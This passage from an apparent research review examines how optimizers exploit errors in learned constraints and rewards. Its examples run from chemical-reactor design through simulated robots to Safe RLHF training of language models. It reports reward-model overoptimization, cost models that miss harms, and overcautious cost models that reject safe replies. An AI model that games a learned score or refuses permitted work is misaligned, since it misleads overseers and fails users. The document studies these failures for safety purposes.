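The guarantee from Ovalle and colleagues assumes that acceptance does not change the chance that the interval contains the true value, both among designs that truly break the constraint and among those that truly satisfy it. They consider this independence assumption reasonable, but concede that it could fail if the accepted designs tend to come from regions where coverage is poor.

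Taken literally, the assumption can't hold for any miss, meaning a design that breaks the constraint although its whole interval lies in the allowed range. The interval for such a design excludes the true value, yet the assumption gives it at least a 90% chance of containing that value. The assumption can therefore hold only if there are no misses, which is a stronger result than the theorem is meant to establish. Ovalle and colleagues checked coverage on 1,000 new designs and found it close to the target, but those designs were random, so the check provides little evidence about coverage for the designs an optimizer picks.

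Thind and colleagues got much worse results with the same method. The next table compares the method with other remedies, each tuned to give up the same amount of objective value.

| Remedy | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal constraint learning | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| The same, retrained with returned and boundary designs | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |
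| Margin for a higher coverage level | 29% | 20% | 8% |
| Five surrogates that vote | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Box around the training designs | 28% | 26% | 20% |
| Correction fitted to returned and boundary designs | 7% | 8% | 10% |

*Share of returned designs that break the true constraint, at the cost of conformal constraint learning in its published form. Some entries average fewer than five runs.*

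The two groups used different surrogates and solvers, and this comparison includes the cost functions aimed at the surrogate's errors, so it doesn't refute the original results on the reactor. But it shows that a method can meet its target with one set of objectives and miss it badly with another.

### Higher coverage and trust regions

Demanding higher coverage is the simplest remedy, and its effect can be abrupt. On the methane reactor, Thind and colleagues raised the coverage target in steps for a surrogate that was a fitted formula. At a target of 98%, the margin still covered only 63% to 80% of the returned designs. At 99% it covered all of them, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse than with the 90% margin. With a neural-network surrogate, the 99% margin worsened objective values by less, 3% to 12%, and covered 76% to 96% of the designs. An engineer who can't simulate the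 returned designs can't tell whether the margin covers all of them or only some.

Trust regions instead keep the optimizer near the training data. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) compares several. The loosest is a box that holds each variable between its lowest and highest values in the data. A convex hull is tighter and allows only weighted averages of the training designs. The paper's own version, the extended hull, also requires the predicted outcomes to be the same weighted averages of the observed outcomes, so it excludes predictions that are out of line with nearby data.

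They tested these regions in a pricing problem where two products share a cap on total demand. The ordinary hull reduced the typical violation of the cap by only 1% compared with the box. The extended hull reduced it by 89%, but the revenue it found was almost eleven times as far from the true optimum as under the box. Slightly enlarged versions of the extended hull performed no better than the box. In another test problem, with five variables, the extended hull eliminated the typical violation but doubled the error in the optimal value.

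A trust region is a remedy for extremal Goodhart, where the optimizer reaches designs unlike any in the data, but it can't correct the surrogate's errors on familiar designs. That may be why it did poorly in the comparison by Thind and colleagues, where the methane training designs were spread evenly over the whole range the solver could search. Even a convex hull, which required more computation than any other remedy they compared on that reactor, left between 9 and 63 violations per 200 cost functions.

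### Calibrating on the designs the optimizer returns

The last row of the comparison table shows selected-risk calibration, the framework that Thind and colleagues propose. The engineer simulates the designs that the solver returns for a sample of cost functions, then uses the errors she finds to correct the constraint. The choice of data seems to matter a lot, at least on the methane reactor, where just retraining the older method's uncertainty model with the same extra designs cut its violations from 33% to 12%.

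After fixing a margin, the engineer certifies it in a separate step. She draws 300 new cost functions and counts how many of the returned designs break the true constraint. For a target risk of 12%, she certifies the margin only if at most 19 designs (6.3%) do. A risk of exactly 12% would produce 36 violations on average. The rule is this strict because the study tested 40 margins and limited the total chance of wrongly certifying any of them to 5%, which allows a chance of about one in 800 for each margin.

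By that rule, 28 of the 40 margins passed. Thind and colleagues checked 22 of these on 200 more cost functions each. None exceeded the target violation rate, and the highest rate was 5%. They also checked eight of the rejected margins, which had rates of 13% to 20%, so none of those eight had been wrongly rejected.

Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulations, and in one run on the methane reactor none of the three candidate margins passed. The certificate applies only to the solver and the mix of cost functions used in the test. If one in ten future cost functions were of a new kind, the 12% bound could rise to 22%. Because the target is an average over the five families, a margin could meet it even with a 60% risk in one family, if the other four had none.

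### What may differ for language models

These systems have five to eight variables, but text can vary in far more ways, and some remedies don't scale well to that. Zhu and Burer cite an argument that with 100 or more variables, new data almost never fall inside the convex hull of the old data. If so, a filter that accepted only replies inside the hull would block nearly all of them.

The solvers are also unusually thorough. In the certification study, the solver started from 500 different points for each cost function and often stopped exactly on the learned boundary. An assistant that picks the best of a few sampled drafts searches far less thoroughly. Its drafts come from a known distribution, so the mathematical obstacle to reweighting disappears. *Conformal Policy Control* uses this kind of overlap, taking data from a policy already known to be safe to decide how far an optimized policy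 may depart from it. Its experiments include question answering in natural language. Training a model for many steps on a reward, with learned costs as the limit, is a harder case.

The largest difference is how hard it is to find the true value. For a harm score, one certificate would require 1,800 careful human judgments in place of the 1,800 simulations, and the people making them sometimes disagree and can't observe harm that comes later.

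In an example without a simulator, Zhu and Burer set avocado prices for eight American regions using a demand model trained on past sales. With no trust region, the optimizer chose the maximum price of $2.00 in seven of the eight regions, against a historical average of $1.14. The model predicted a weekly profit of $45.8 million, although typical revenue in a comparable week was $31.1 million. The box reduced the predicted profit to $39.5 million, and the extended hull reduced it to $32.5 million. The lower figures look more believable, but nobody can measure the error in any of them because the true demand is unknown.

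## Simulated agents trained with learned cost functions

Studies of simulated robots and vehicles are closer to AI training than studies of reactors or avocado prices, and they share the main advantage of the engineering studies, which is that researchers can measure the true cost. The simulator counts every collision, so researchers can train an agent under a learned cost and then check the true one.

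Most of this work uses a constrained Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ an agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. Its policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le d,$$

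where the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight and $d$ is the limit. This is a limit on the average over many runs, and training usually enforces it with an adjustable weight on the cost.

The environment supplies the cost in the textbook version, but in the version closest to a harm score, the developer has to learn the cost from people's judgments.

### Learning a cost from comparisons

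It is hard to put a number on how dangerous a drive was, and easier to say which of two drives was worse. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such judgments into numbers. If a cost model assigns total costs $\hat C(\tau_1)$ and $\hat C(\tau_2)$ to two runs, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\bigl(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

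Training adjusts the cost model until these probabilities fit the comparisons. The probabilities depend only on differences in cost, so adding 100 to every cost wouldn't change any prediction, and comparisons alone can't determine the limit. Developers therefore also ask people to label runs as safe or unsafe. A label works like a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, which has a learned cost of 0. The probability that a run is safe is then $\sigma(-\hat C)$, and the agent must keep its average learned cost at or below 0.

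Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that a learned cost function can rank runs correctly and still underestimate their average cost. Accidents tend to cluster, because a robot that has just hit one obstacle is often still surrounded by others. A few runs therefore have very high true costs, while the distribution of learned costs is nearly symmetric.

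Suppose the limit on average true cost is 20, and nine runs have a true cost of 10 while one has a true cost of 150. The true average is 24, which exceeds the limit. A cost model might give the nine runs −1 each and the bad run 3. It ranks the bad run last and labels every run correctly, but the average learned cost is −0.6, which satisfies the limit. Further training would raise the 3 only slightly, because the model already gives the bad run a 95% probability of being unsafe.

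### A satisfied learned limit and a broken true one

Li and colleagues tested this on six tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots. In three tasks, a robot runs as fast as it can and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step above a speed limit. In the three navigation tasks, Goal, Push and Button, it moves around obstacles to a target and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. The comparisons and labels came from the true cost, not from people, so they contained no human error. The table shows the navigation tasks.

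| Task (true limit) | Trained on true cost | Standard Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry with dead zone | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7 / 23.5 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 8.2 / 5.8 |
| Push (35) | 36.2 / 4.8 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 20.1 / 1.1 |
| Button (40) | 38.3 / 9.0 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 4.3 / −2.0 |

*True cost, then reward, averaged over five training runs. RLSF is an earlier method that learns whether each state is safe.*

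The effect is clearest in Button. The agent trained on standard Bradley–Terry costs had an average learned cost of −0.51, within its limit of 0, but its true cost was 27% over the true limit. An agent trained on the true cost earned the same reward and stayed within the limit, so the first agent's extra collisions did not increase its reward. On the running tasks, the agent trained on standard costs exceeded the limit of 5 in two of three cases, but by less than 1.

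The cost models' accuracy did not predict the violation. On Button, the standard model was right 82% of the time and the dead-zone model 80%, a difference within the noise. A developer who chose the more accurate model would have picked the standard one, which led to the violation.

### The dead zone

The dead zone changes the training loss for unsafe runs by computing the probability that a run is unsafe as $\sigma(\hat C - \delta)$ instead of $\sigma(\hat C)$. A learned cost slightly above 0 therefore no longer counts as a good prediction for an unsafe run. The bad run in the example now needs a cost of $3 + \delta$ to reach a 95% probability. If $\delta$ is above 6, the average cost of the ten runs rises above 0 and the agent has to change its behaviour.

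With $\delta = 1$, the true cost stayed within the limit on all six tasks, but reward on the navigation tasks was 3% to 22% lower than with the standard model. On Goal, $\delta = 0.1$ left the true cost at 27.5, while $\delta = 2$ lowered it to 16.5 but reduced reward further.

But the labels can't determine the right value of $\delta$. If the bad run in the example had a true cost of 60 instead of 150, the true average would be 15 and the policy would be acceptable. Error-free comparisons and labels would be identical in the two cases, so no method that uses only those can distinguish them. Li and colleagues adjust $\delta$ during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share, but that share doesn't measure how bad the unsafe runs are. They could also compare values of $\delta$ against the true cost, which a developer without a simulator can't do.

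Heavy tails may not be the whole explanation either. In a driving simulator, the agent trained with the standard model again broke the true limit, while the agent trained with the dead-zone model didn't. But when the paper compares the distributions of learned and true costs on the blocked-road task, the two models' learned costs are almost equally far from the true ones.

### Errors present from the start and errors created by selection

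An agent trained to stay within a learned cost limit can still exceed the true limit for two reasons. The cost model may be wrong even about ordinary runs, or optimizing for reward may lead the agent to runs whose cost the model underestimates. Only the second is a Goodhart effect. Most studies of simulated agents don't separate the two, although a simulator makes it possible to do so.

Li and colleagues mainly describe an error of the first kind. They scored the same 5,000 runs of Goal with each cost model. The true average cost was over the limit, but the standard model's average was under it. Because all the models scored the same runs, this error doesn't depend on an agent exploiting one model's mistakes.

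Another of their experiments may show selection. When they trained the dead-zone cost model only on runs collected in advance, the agent's true cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit. Adding labels for a small number of the agent's own runs brought both costs within the limit. This would be expected if the agent had drifted towards runs whose cost the fixed model underestimated, but $\delta$ also changed during this stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A better test would be the matched comparison that Thind and colleagues made for engineering designs. Here, it would compare a fixed cost model's error on the trained agent's runs with its error on random runs that have the same learned cost.

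Even if the environment reports the true cost of every step, the agent still has to predict future costs, using a network called a cost critic. When the average cost is over the limit, training moves the policy towards actions with low predicted cost, which tends to favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose five actions all have a true future cost of 10 and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The lowest of the five predictions then averages 7.7. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, and the underestimation can build up because the critic learns its predictions for earlier states partly from its predictions for later ones.

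*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found severe underestimation of this kind in a standard algorithm. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found it in two others by comparing the critic's predictions with the average cost of 1,000 actual episodes. These comparisons measure the critic's total error, so they are consistent with the selection account but don't rule out ordinary inaccuracy. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) attributes violations both to bias in the critic and to exploration that ignores cost.

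A penalty would bias the critic in the same way, but a limit also requires the cost estimate to be accurate in absolute terms, because training compares it with a fixed number. As Wu and colleagues point out, a reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly.

### A cost model with no record of the harm

In all these cases the cost model still gives the agent some information about which actions cost more. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) constructs a case where it gives none. An agent chooses once between two actions under a cost limit of 0. The training data contain no example of the unsafe event, so the learned cost $\hat c$ is 0 for both actions.

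| Action | Reward | True cost | Learned cost | Value to the agent, $r - \beta \hat c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent takes the unsafe action and the environment returns a true cost of 1. Training then raises the weight $\beta$ on the learned cost, but the learned cost of this action is zero, so the agent keeps taking it while $\beta$ grows without limit.

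A very small difference in learned cost would prevent this. If the model gave the unsafe action a cost of 0.01, the agent would switch to the safe action once $\beta$ passed 100, and $\beta$ would then stop rising. So in this setting, an adjustable weight can correct a cost model that badly underestimates a harm, but not one that misses it entirely.

It also matters which cost sets the weight. In this example the weight responds to the true cost, so a developer would see it rising with no effect and could suspect a blind spot. If it responded to the learned cost instead, it would never change, and the agent would appear to meet the limit perfectly.

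Shmueli and Shperberg studied the less extreme version in teams of simulated agents that fight StarCraft battles or jointly control a robot. The agents do most of their training inside a world model, a learned simulator that also predicts costs. Over windows of 14 steps, the world model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs, and its predictions were about a third too low on one StarCraft task and one robot task. But on recorded data from the StarCraft task, the model's cost predictor had a bias of less than 1%. Much of the shortfall on that task probably came from wrong predictions about which situations the team would get into, and testing the cost predictor on recorded data would not have revealed it.

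### Overcautious costs

Learned costs can also be far too high. RLSF, the last column in the earlier table, classifies each state as safe or unsafe and adds up the unsafe ones. With feedback only on whole runs, it seems to count many harmless states as unsafe. On Goal, its learned cost averaged 89.5 for runs with a true cost of 8.2. The limit was 20, so the agent was well under it by true cost but far over it by learned cost, and it earned about a quarter of the reward available under the true cost. Its designers used finer-grained feedback for complex tasks, so the comparison may be unfair. But RLSF's accuracy on Goal was 83%, close to the 85% of the standard Bradley–Terry model, which led to too little caution rather than too much.

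Too much weight on cost can do similar damage and can even raise the true cost. In one StarCraft scenario, Shmueli and Shperberg assigned a cost of 1 to each of a team's eight units that died, and usually to each that survived while enemies remained. With no weight on cost, the team won 63% of its battles at an average cost of 5.28. With a weight of 1, it won 97% at an average cost of 1.75. With a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat, won no battles, and incurred the maximum cost of 8.

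### Pessimistic cost bounds

A common remedy for underestimation is to train several cost critics and use a deliberately high estimate. Wu and colleagues use the critics' average prediction plus $k$ times their standard deviation. If five critics predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so with $k = 2$ the estimated cost is 12.8. This encourages the agent to stay where the critics' predictions are similar.

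The bound also excludes policies that would have met the limit. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which uses the same kind of bound, accepts this in exchange for safety. Wu and colleagues try to recover the lost reward by stabilizing training near the current policy, so that the critics' estimates converge there and the margin shrinks. They report about the same final reward as leading methods that need far more data, with fewer violations during training.

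Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add a fallback. Their method sums the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, and hands control to a known cautious policy if the total reaches the limit. They prove that this keeps the agent within the limit throughout training with high probability, provided the cautious policy is safe and the uncertainty estimates are sound. The proof takes the cost function as given and treats only the environment's dynamics as unknown, so it doesn't cover a wrong harm score.

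This kind of pessimism works only when the critics' predictions differ. In the two-action example, several critics trained on the same data could all predict a cost of 0 for the unsafe action. The standard deviation would then be 0, and the bound would add nothing to the predicted cost.

### Limits on the tail

Some methods limit the probability of a terrible run instead of the average cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, require that a run's total cost exceed a budget $\ell$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

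$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2} \qquad \text{for } \mu < \ell.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this means keeping the average cost at least seven standard deviations below the budget. If costs were normally distributed, about two would be enough. The extra caution has some justification, because on one task the budget was about six standard deviations above the average, where a normal distribution predicts roughly one violation in a billion runs, and the actual rate was about two million times higher.

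| Method | Robot with a battery budget | Robot avoiding hazards | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 69% / 1,321 | 51% / 69.0 | 31% / 1.00 |
| Limit on the measured share of runs over budget | 3.0% / 203 | 6.0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 0.96 |
| Limit on the average cost of the worst runs | 3.8% / 123 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2% / 81 | 1.1% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 0.67 |

*Share of runs over budget (the target was at most 2%), then reward. The table leaves out a second method that limits the worst runs.*

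Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it earned 30% to 67% less reward than the method in the second row, which missed the target each time. On the battery task, Canary was the only method to meet the target on average, and it earned 6% as much reward as an agent with no limit.

All these agents trained on the true cost. A learned cost that understates the differences between the worst runs, as the standard Bradley–Terry model does, would probably also understate the standard deviation. A margin of seven standard deviations could then be much smaller than it appears.

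## Language models trained with cost limits and capped rewards

Developers who train a language model against a learned cost have no simulator to count the true harm, so they have to rely on human judgment to measure it.

Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to raise the reward predicted for its replies. The objective usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's replies become statistically less like those of the starting model.

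In the standard version, one reward model has to represent both usefulness and safety. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. A person giving one overall preference has to weigh the two, and the reward model learns that weighting.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (2023) separates judgments of helpfulness from judgments of harmlessness. Crowdworkers marked each reply as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

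A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, which place the boundary between safe and harmful at a cost of 0. Training then solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C(y)] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Training enforces the limit with an adjustable multiplier on the cost.

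The researchers ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators and GPT-4 also compared the two models' replies. In the human ratings, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale implies that it would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original. GPT-4's ratings imply win rates of about 80% and 82%.

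People did much of the judging, so these gains don't rest only on the cost model's own scores. But in each round crowdworkers labelled fresh replies from the current model, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models on them, so the cost model kept learning from the outputs that optimization had produced. The result is good evidence for a limit combined with regular relabelling, and weaker evidence about a limit on a fixed score. It also can't reveal harms that crowdworkers don't notice when reading a reply, since they supplied both the training labels and the final judgements.

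The cost model classified 95.6% of its test replies correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. This drop is consistent with training having removed the obviously harmful replies and left the harder cases. But from the second round the researchers also added prompts that had got past the language model's safeguards, so harder prompts alone may explain the drop.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) later found the same advantage for separate helpfulness and harmlessness training on several Llama-family models. It compared this approach with RLHF on a single preference, so the result supports combining separate judgments with a limit but doesn't show how much each contributes.

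### A cost model that reacts to keywords

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticizes the cost model in this method for reacting to sensitive words more than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The reply is that nobody can do it without a lockpick, and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The older cost model scores this reply at 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while the replacement scores it at 0.05. In another example, someone wants sensitive information from government databases, and the reply refuses because social engineering is "dangerous and unethical". The older model scores this refusal at 0.70, also unsafe, while the replacement scores it at 0.35, which counts as safe.

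Both examples are false alarms, but the same weakness could let a harmful reply pass if it avoids the flagged words. An optimizer searching for high reward under a limit would benefit from such errors.

A second criticism is that when crowdworkers compare two harmless replies, the cost model must still give one of them a higher cost. Five replies to a prompt make ten pairs to rank but have only five safety labels, and the paper gives a toy example in which the rankings push a harmless reply's cost above 0.

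Ranking doesn't make this outcome inevitable, because a cost model could rank five harmless replies correctly by scoring them −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1. The risk arises when the model can't fit every comparison and every label, and gets some labels wrong to fit more comparisons. The training loss in *Safe RLHF* also counts both replies' labels in every pair, which gives 20 label terms for the 10 comparisons. The labels should therefore carry more weight than if each of the five were counted once.

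The replacement cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 prompts and replies that people labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. *Safe RLHF* had earlier tested a safety classifier's output as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm, as judged by GPT-4, than its combined model. The newer classifier may do better because its training data was chosen to include harmless replies with alarming words and harmful replies to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

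### A fixed penalty for breaking the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also drops the adjustable multiplier. It keeps the limit on average cost but penalizes only the excess, with a fixed weight:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\pi), 0\}.$$

Here $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The best policy within the limit has no penalty, so a policy that beats it on this objective must get enough extra reward to offset its penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, its excess cost can be at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. With rewards from 0 to 10 and $\lambda = 100$, the average cost could exceed the limit by at most 0.1.

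This guarantee applies to the learned cost, and only if training finds the best policy. In practice, the researchers chose a moderate weight by experiment. The classifier's scores also lie between 0 and 1, so no single reply can get an enormously negative cost that offsets many bad replies.

To compare the two cost models, the researchers generated replies to 1,000 prompts with each trained language model, scored every reply with both cost models, and had human experts check the accepted ones.

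| Replies from the model trained with | Scored by | Accepted | Harmful among accepted | Miss share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | older cost model | 94 | 8 | 8.5% |
| *Safe RLHF* | new cost model | 786 | 72 | 9.2% |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | older cost model | 230 | 13 | 5.7% |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | new cost model | 898 | 56 | 6.2% |

*Miss shares calculated from the counts.*

The new cost model accepts four to eight times as many replies as the older one, with almost the same miss share. This makes it much more useful, since the older model rejected hundreds of replies that experts considered safe. But the replies it accepts are no less likely to be harmful, so the new model mainly corrects overcaution.

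The table also allows a rough check for exploitation. If training had steered each language model towards harmful replies that its own cost model misses, that cost model should have a noticeably higher miss share on the language model's replies than the other cost model. The differences are below one percentage point and go in opposite directions. Because two of the rows contain only 8 and 13 misses, and the acceptance rates differ so much, this comparison can rule out only a large effect.

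Human evaluators also compared the two language models on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred the new one 677 times and the older one 455 times, with 40 ties. The margin for helpfulness was smaller (602 to 503). On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, the new cost model classified 14 of the new language model's replies as unsafe and 98 of the older one's. This gap is larger but is weaker evidence, because the new language model had trained against that cost model. The main comparison changes both the cost model and the form of the penalty, so it can't show which of them helped.

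### High-confidence limits

The older cost model accepted only 94 of 1,000 replies from a language model trained to keep average cost within a limit. The test set included jailbreaks, so its prompts probably differed from those used in training. Still, the result gives developers a reason to test the finished model instead of assuming that training met the limit.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a test to Safe RLHF. They set aside some prompts before training. During training they require the average learned cost plus a generous margin to stay within the limit, which makes the model more likely to pass later. The finished model then answers the reserved prompts, the cost model scores the $m$ replies, and the developer accepts the language model only if

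$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau,$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost, $s$ its standard deviation across replies, $\tau$ the limit, and $t$ a multiplier from Student's t-distribution. Otherwise the procedure returns no model at all.

Suppose the limit is 0 and the developer tolerates a 10% chance of accepting a model that breaks it. With 1,000 replies and a standard deviation of 4, the margin is about 0.16. A model with an average test cost of −0.5 passes, but one with an average of −0.1 fails, even though −0.1 is within the limit.

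This guarantee survives policy optimization in a narrow sense. Thind and colleagues showed that a margin calibrated on random inputs can fail for the inputs an optimizer selects. Here, optimization ends before the test begins and doesn't use the test prompts, so the replies are a fair sample of the final policy's output. Testing the final policy also avoids a weakness of adjustable multipliers. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard methods guarantee convergence only on average over training, while developers deploy the last version of the model.

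A developer could still undermine the guarantee by repeating the test. If the developer tested ten candidates, each with an average cost just over the limit and each on a fresh set of prompts, the chance that at least one would pass could reach 65%. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection and that harmful prompts may become more common.

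The larger problem is that the test bounds the cost estimated by the same cost model that guided training. If training has produced harmful replies that the cost model scores too low, those replies make the test easier to pass. The bound also applies to the average, so very low scores can offset high ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* found this effect, called "safety compensation", in average limits.

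Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons and leave out the safety labels that *Safe RLHF* used, so a cost of 0 need not mark the point where people start calling a reply harmful. Even if the procedure certifies that the average cost is below 0, that could be weak evidence of how many replies are harmful.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method never returned a model that broke the learned limit. If the trials were independent, this result is just enough to support a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether it would reject a bad one. In single runs on a larger model at five different limits, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

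There is less evidence from outside the cost model. GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 100 prompts and rated the new method's reply more harmless in 46 cases, Safe RLHF's in 29, and neither in 25. A developer could get a guarantee about harm as people judge it by keeping the procedure and having people label the test replies. The statistics would work just as well, and people would catch harmful replies that the cost model misses.

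### Maximizing a reward model and capping it

Researchers have studied exploitation more directly in reward models than in cost models. The usual baseline is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and others, which replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels replies, a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and training maximizes the proxy reward. The gold model can then score every stage of training without human judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward rises for a while and then often falls. Larger proxies and more training data reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

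One response is to stop the proxy from rising past the point where it stops being useful. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023, called constrained PPO after the training algorithm it modifies. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reran it as a baseline. They first trained models to maximize the proxy without restraint and plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward. They repeated this several times and took the lowest proxy reward at which the gold reward began to fall. A new run then solved

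$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R(y)] = \theta,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\hat R$ the proxy reward and $\theta$ the chosen point. The multiplier can be negative, so training pushes the proxy reward back down if it overshoots.

The gold model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 57,000 preference pairs. It relabelled 30,000 examples to train proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The language model was again Alpaca-7B. Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward close to the chosen point, but the gold reward continued to change. Dai and colleagues concluded that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins.

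For example, suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus a bonus for padding, and in the calibration run the gold reward peaked when quality was 8 and the bonus was 2. The cap is therefore 10. A later run can also reach 10 with quality at 5 and a bonus of 5, so it gets the same proxy reward for lower quality. A harm limit has the same weakness, since the score can stay constant while the true value changes. Reply length in the constrained runs varied unpredictably, which fits the example, although Dai and colleagues also attribute this to the instability of the multiplier method.

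The rerun isn't a decisive test of the original proposal. Moskovitz and colleagues used several rule-based rewards, whereas Dai and colleagues used one learned reward model and bounded the multiplier differently. Dai and colleagues were also comparing the proposal with their own competing method.

Their own method instead discourages replies containing tokens (words or pieces of words) that would be very improbable in the reward model's training data, because the proxy is less accurate on such replies. It agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the reply contained no such tokens and on 58.1% when it did, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was about 18 percentage points in this run, and about 9 and 16 in two repetitions. As ordinary training continued, a growing share of replies contained these tokens. These results show extremal Goodhart in a language model, and suggest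 that restricting how unusual the replies can be may work better than capping the score.

A further experiment used GPT-4o in place of human judges. The proxy reward rose throughout training with every method. The model from ordinary training beat the starting model in 50.8% of comparisons halfway through and 46.8% at the end, while the win rate for the method that avoids improbable tokens rose from 57.5% to 61.5%. Dai and colleagues didn't include the capped method in this test.

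These experiments don't transfer easily to harm limits. They cap a measure of quality, and once the proxy reaches the cap, training aims only to keep the model close to its starting point, which discourages strange outputs. Under a harm limit, training still aims to raise the reward, which may push the model towards harmful outputs that get low harm scores. Finding $\theta$ also required the gold model. The equivalent for a harm score would be to measure true harm at many stages of training, and a developer who could do that easily would have less need for the score.

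### One cost model as a limit and as a penalty

*Safe RLHF* itself compares the two approaches more directly for harm. It uses the same kind of cost model either as a limit with an adjustable multiplier or as a penalty with a fixed weight, and has GPT-4 compare the resulting models with Alpaca-7B. The seven fixed weights range from 0.01, at which training nearly ignores the harm score, to 100, at which training does little except minimize it.

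The limit gave a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than any of the fixed weights tested. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the limit did.

It is less clear why the limit did better than the fixed weights. In theory, with a KL penalty, some fixed weight on cost should lead to the same policy as a limit on average cost if training converges. The limit's advantage must therefore come from reaching a weight the researchers didn't try, from changing the weight during training, or from runs that hadn't converged. All three are possible even if the limit doesn't make the cost model harder to exploit.

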